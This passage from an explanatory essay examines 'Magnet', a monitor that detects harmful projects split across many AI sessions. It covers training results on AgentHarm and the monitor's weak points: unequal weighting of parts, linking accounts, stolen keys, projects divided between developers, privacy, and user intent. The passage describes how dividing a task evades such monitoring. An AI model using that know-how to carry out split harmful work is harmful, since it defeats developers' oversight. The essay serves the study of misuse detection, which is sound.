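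Zhang and colleagues did not test whether models obey the rule against splitting. Their main results come from a different version of the specification, which explains the reasons for its principles instead of listing detailed rules. After training on that version, the model's score for carrying out harmful requests on AgentHarm, a test for agents, fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100, while its score on harmless tasks stayed at about 77. The version with the splitting rule performed roughly as well overall. These results suggest that such training makes a model less willing to carry out harmful tasks in general, but they don't show that it would refuse those tasks when they are split into pieces.

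### Honest work with the same parts

Cash is easy to add up because every dollar counts the same. The parts of a harmful project don't have a common unit, and Magnet counts them equally. Suppose four of a project's five parts are ordinary web design and the fifth is rare and dangerous. A web designer could reach 80 percent without doing anything wrong, while someone who obtained only the dangerous part would be at 20 percent. Giving the rare part more weight would help, but experts would have to decide how much more for every project on their list.

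It can also be hard to tell which accounts belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to change than a user ID. But each of these can also link accounts that belong to different people. If Magnet combined the sessions of everyone on a university's network, the shared list would soon contain parts from hundreds of unrelated courses. Access keys can also be stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A detector that kept one list per customer would have added the hacker's work to the list of the customer whose key was stolen. And if someone divides a project between two AI developers' systems, neither developer sees all of it.

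To find a divided project, a developer has to analyze the sessions of people it has no reason to suspect. The Dutch data protection authority objected to this kind of analysis when banks wanted to pool payment data, and Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Magnet's ones and zeros reveal less than full conversations would, but a stored list that marks someone as having most of a phishing kit could still do serious damage if it leaked. Mistakes in the list are also harder to correct, because an investigator needs the original conversation to check an entry. The developer must therefore either keep the text for a long time or act on alarms it can't check.

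Even an accurate list would not show what the user intended. A company that tests its own employees with fake phishing emails needs the same parts as a criminal, and it may spread the work over many sessions because the job takes several weeks. Magnet ignores any explanation the company gives in its requests, since a criminal could write the same words. Just as a bank can ask to see a shop's till records, the AI developer could ask for the contract that authorizes the test. It would have to ask before blocking the account to avoid interrupting honest work.
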